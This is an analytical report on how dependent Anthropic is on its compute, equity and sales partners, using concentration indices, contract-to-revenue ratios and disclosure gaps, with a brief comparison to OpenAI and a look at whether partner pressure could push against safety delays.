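Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but a lab that relied on one partner for most of its computing or customers might have had to accept them. An outsider can estimate this kind of dependence by recording each partner's share of the lab's votes, equity, computing supply, sales and debt. The outsider can then ask how long the lab would need to replace what each partner provides, and what that would cost.

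Every entry needs a date and a source. A missing figure should be recorded as "undisclosed", because treating it as zero makes the lab look more independent than it may be.

### Anthropic's main suppliers

The equity figures below are from after the November 2026 listing. Zinner describes most of Amazon's and Google's financing.

| Partner | Votes on ordinary business | Equity | Computing Anthropic has promised to buy | Sales of Claude | Debt and promised funding |
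|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion | Through AWS; amount undisclosed | $6.2 billion of notes before the listing; up to $15 billion more |
| Google | None | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | Through Google Cloud; amount undisclosed | Up to $20 billion, less as much as $10 billion for shares bought at the listing |
| Microsoft | None from its Class N shares | Undisclosed | At least $44.9 billion | Through Azure; amount undisclosed | Unconfirmed |
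| Broadcom | None from its Class N shares | Undisclosed | $125.2 billion | None known | Up to $42 billion of notes to cover rent |
| SpaceX | None known | None known | Up to $120.5 billion | None known | None known |

Anthropic could repay Amazon's principal from its cash, and other investors can now buy a partner's shares on the stock market, but the computing and sales that partners provide would be much harder to replace.

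### How concentrated is the computing?

Google accounts for about 44% of Anthropic's $276.2 billion in minimum commitments to the three clouds, Amazon for 40% and Microsoft for 16%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the results, which gives 1 for a single supplier:

0.44² + 0.40² + 0.16² ≈ 0.38

Three equal suppliers would score 0.33, so Anthropic has divided this spending fairly evenly. But Sean calculates that the three clouds account for only 31% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic had committed by early November. The score depends heavily on which suppliers are counted.

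| Suppliers counted | Index |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 0.38 |
| The same three, Broadcom and SpaceX | 0.22 |
| The same five, with Google and Broadcom as one supplier | 0.33 |

The last row is relevant because Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic, which are chips it designs with Google. A flaw in those chips could affect capacity from both companies. TSMC also makes many of the chips in all five rows, and the index does not capture this shared dependence.

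The five suppliers account for only about $522 billion, or 58% of the total. If many small suppliers shared the rest, the index for all the commitments would be about 0.07. It would be much higher if one company supplied most of the rest.

Contract length also matters. Google, Amazon and Microsoft will together receive about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads the minimum payments evenly. SpaceX, which can leave on 90 days' notice, would alone receive about $37 billion a year at full capacity, so it could become Anthropic's largest supplier by annual spending.

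### How long would replacement take?

Anthropic's recent contracts give a rough idea of how long compute deals take to come into full effect. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity it was getting from SpaceX about seven months after their first agreement. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025, and the minimum-spending period began a year later.

Suppose SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic took seven months to replace the capacity. Anthropic would be short of capacity for four months and would save the roughly $12.4 billion it would have paid SpaceX over that time. But in the third quarter it earned $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. Unless it could cut training instead of serving fewer customers, it might lose more in revenue than it saved on computing.

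Google's capacity would be expensive to replace quickly because, as Rijo reports, Anthropic pays more for short-term computing than for computing under multi-year contracts. If short-term computing cost 50% more, replacing the capacity for which Anthropic has promised Google $16.5 billion a year would add about $8.3 billion to Anthropic's annual costs, or 12% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

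Anthropic might not find the capacity at any reasonable price. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon expected to fall short of demand in 2026 even after raising its capital spending to $220 billion.

Anthropic can reduce the delay by moving work between chips. It uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and can choose among them by price and performance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). A reviewer should ask Anthropic for the largest share of its work it has moved in a month, since losing a supplier might require it to move far more.

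### The commitments compared with revenue

At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Its minimum commitments to the three clouds total roughly four times that, to be spent over seven to ten years, so the average yearly payment is about half its current revenue.

The full set of commitments is harder to afford. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion in its 10 November amendment before the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than 1.5 times its current annual revenue. To keep this spending at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year.

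Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, and its revenue has been growing fast. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. It has since signed most of its large contracts, so a reviewer should ask whether it still plans this cautiously and what revenue the scenario assumes.

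### Sales through the clouds' marketplaces

Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026 and 44% over the first nine months, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales grew that quarter, but direct sales grew faster.

A falling share suggests that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on marketplaces, though one quarter's data is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic has not published how much of its revenue comes through each cloud, so an outsider cannot tell whether losing one marketplace would affect 5% of revenue or 30%.

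Anthropic has direct contracts with marketplace customers, so it could contact them if a cloud stopped selling Claude. Those customers could also buy Claude through another cloud. Suppose a marketplace supplied 20% of revenue and half of that business moved elsewhere within three months. Anthropic would then still be losing about $1.7 billion in revenue each quarter.

Marketplaces also charge for their services and collect customers' payments. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites Reuters' calculation that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. At the end of that year, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it. A dispute with them could therefore delay Anthropic's cash even if its customers paid on time.

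### What can be filled in for OpenAI?

OpenAI's draft registration statement is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders have to rely mainly on partners' announcements and press reports.

| Entry | Available | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Each investor's current votes on other matters |
| Equity | Microsoft about 27% in October 2025; Amazon reportedly about 5% in July 2026 | A current list of shareholders |
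| Computing | Announced contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | Most of the cancellation terms |
| Sales | Microsoft receives about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, up to a cap | Sales through Azure and AWS |
| Debt | Unconfirmed | Loans, repayment dates and security |

*OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) gives the share of OpenAI's revenue that Microsoft is entitled to. This figure does not show how many customers OpenAI reaches through Microsoft.

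AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI. Oracle has about $300 billion and Microsoft $250 billion. Amazon appears to have about $138 billion, since AIStockWire counts $248 billion for it from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. These figures give a concentration index of about 0.32. But the tracker mixes firm commitments with maximum amounts, so OpenAI's minimum commitments could be smaller, and either more or less concentrated.

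Comparing contracts with revenue is also difficult. An October post by Cape Fear Advisors, also called *Adding It Up* (2026), cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. At that rate, OpenAI's contracts would equal about 15 years of revenue. AIStockWire's $671.5 billion total for Anthropic equals about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

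However, Anthropic's revenue includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI's does not. Without the roughly 40% of third-quarter revenue that came through marketplaces, Anthropic's contracts would equal over 16 years of revenue, a slightly higher ratio than OpenAI's. The available figures are therefore not enough to tell which lab has promised more relative to its sales.

### Why the public record is incomplete

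US reporting rules mostly depend on how large a customer or transaction is in a single year, so a contract worth over $100 billion can seem minor for a very large supplier if it lasts long enough. Anthropic's commitment to Google, for example, averages about 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

Companies often report a large customer's share of revenue without naming the customer, and filings commonly identify such customers only by letters. Sean (2026) notes in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that the largest customers of the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius supplied 30% and 33% of their revenue, respectively, in the quarter to September 2026. Anthropic also withheld the names of two customers that each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025.

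Non-voting shares create another gap. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's lists of principal holders and related persons depend on voting securities. A reader who looks only at those lists would miss Amazon and Google.

#### Four of eighteen relationships

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's 10 November prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings across eighteen relationships, counting Google's investment and cloud contract separately. Anthropic and the partner both named only four of these relationships: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and Nscale, a data-centre company. Eight were named only by Anthropic, four only by the partner, and two by neither.

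Akamai, which sells cloud services, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Alphabet described a $20 billion commitment to "a private company", and neither Alphabet nor Microsoft named Anthropic in its 2026 filings.

This is weak evidence that anyone hid a relationship. Microsoft had publicly announced its deal with Anthropic, and the contract is small compared with Microsoft's revenue. Every supplier for which Anthropic's yearly commitment equals at least 39% of revenue named Anthropic somewhere in its 2026 filings. A reviewer should search both companies' filings and announcements before recording a relationship as undisclosed.

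#### The $15.7 billion difference

Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with other accounts of its filings. Its revaluation losses of $72.4 billion in the first half of the year and $21.9 billion in the third quarter add up to the $94.3 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reports for the nine months. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the whole amount to the notes, but the first-half figure also includes derivatives and agreements to issue shares later. Amazon's $146.2 billion has not been cross-checked in this way, so a reviewer should confirm it in Amazon's quarterly report.

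Some difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's estimates is normal because the fair value of a debt partly reflects the borrower's creditworthiness, and the two companies may have made different assumptions about the coming listing. At the $83 offer price, the 1.84 billion shares covered by the notes would have been worth about $153 billion. Amazon's estimate was closer to that figure, but investors set the price seven weeks later, so this does not prove that Anthropic's September estimate was wrong.

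The principal of a partner's convertible notes and the number of shares they can convert into are better measures of a lab's dependence than the notes' reported value, because neither changes when an accountant revises the valuation.

### What partners gain from a higher valuation

Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Nolan reports. Revaluing its holdings after a funding round accounted for $12.3 billion of this. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's third-quarter net income fell 2.4% from a year earlier. Amazon attributed the drop mainly to a $9.5 billion Anthropic gain in the same quarter of 2025.

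Google's gains are harder to isolate. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained $99.03 billion in the second quarter from stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its equity holdings, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the fall in Alphabet's net income to that swing.

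These holdings give partners a strong interest in Anthropic's share price. Counting shares locked in its notes, Amazon has a claim on about 3.5 billion shares. If a delayed model lowered the price by 5% from $83, that claim would lose about $14.5 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS average $11 billion a year. At AWS's third-quarter operating margin of 39%, they would bring Amazon about $4.2 billion in annual profit, so the loss would exceed three years of that profit.

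Before the company listed and the stock market began setting the share price, a partner could also help raise the value of its existing shares by joining a funding round at a higher price. Amazon put $5 billion into the $65 billion Series H, less than a tenth of the total, so other investors probably had more influence on the price.

A partner with this much at stake may want a lab to release models quickly and keep problems private, but it may also want to prevent a disaster that would destroy the lab's value. Amazon reportedly raised concerns about an Anthropic model in June 2026, even though it already had a very large stake in the company and therefore an interest in its valuation.

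### How much do the clouds depend on the labs?

A lab's share of a cloud company's business depends on which part of that business a reviewer looks at. Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to Amazon is about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue but 6% of the $184 billion annualised revenue that Amazon (2026) reported for AWS. Anthropic's whole $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of AWS's backlog, the work customers have ordered but AWS has yet to deliver. With OpenAI's contracts added, the two labs could account for about 43% of the backlog, if it includes the contracts' full value.

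Microsoft shows a similar pattern. OpenAI supplies only about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, but *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributed about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. Losing OpenAI would leave most of Microsoft's business intact but could badly damage its AI business.

Smaller suppliers are far more exposed to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier equals about 39% of revenue at Broadcom and Akamai, 63% at SpaceX and 23 times revenue at Nscale. Such a supplier has little reason to threaten Anthropic, but it may have trouble financing or building everything it has promised. Anthropic could then run short of computing capacity despite its stronger bargaining position.

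Investors seem to recognise this exposure. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% and Oracle's by 6% on 8 October, according to Cape Fear Advisors, after the report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion investors had heard earlier. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw limited near-term contract risk for the large clouds. He thought companies that mainly rent out computing could be more exposed if shortages eased, because they rely on expensive financing.

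While chips are scarce, a large cloud can probably rent a departing lab's capacity to another customer sooner than the lab can find replacement capacity. If supply overtook demand, the cloud would lose more from the lab's departure. A dependence table should therefore include the state of the chip market on the date of each estimate.

### Do several partners make a lab more independent?

A lab with several suppliers can more easily refuse a demand that only one of them cares about. If Amazon insisted that Anthropic use more Trainium chips, for example, Anthropic could buy more capacity from Google or Microsoft. The CMA did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had new computing suppliers.

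Spreading dependence across several partners helps much less when they all want the same thing. Anthropic named seven buyers for its $26 billion sale of Class N shares alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven sell computing or make chips or memory for it, so they would generally benefit if Anthropic kept growing and buying more capacity. Adding another such investor would lower the concentration index without bringing in a partner that favours slower growth.

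The partners' interests still differ in some disputes. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google would earn less from its Anthropic shares but might gain customers for its own Gemini models. Broadcom could still collect rent during the delay, while Amazon might lose marketplace fees. The partners also responded differently to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

A reviewer can test for shared pressure by choosing a specific decision, such as delaying a release for two months, and estimating what each partner would gain or lose from it. If the partners that supply most of the lab's computing would all lose heavily, the lab may face pressure to release the model even if no single partner could force it to. The strength of that pressure is uncertain because no public case shows how Anthropic's current partners would respond to a long and costly safety delay.
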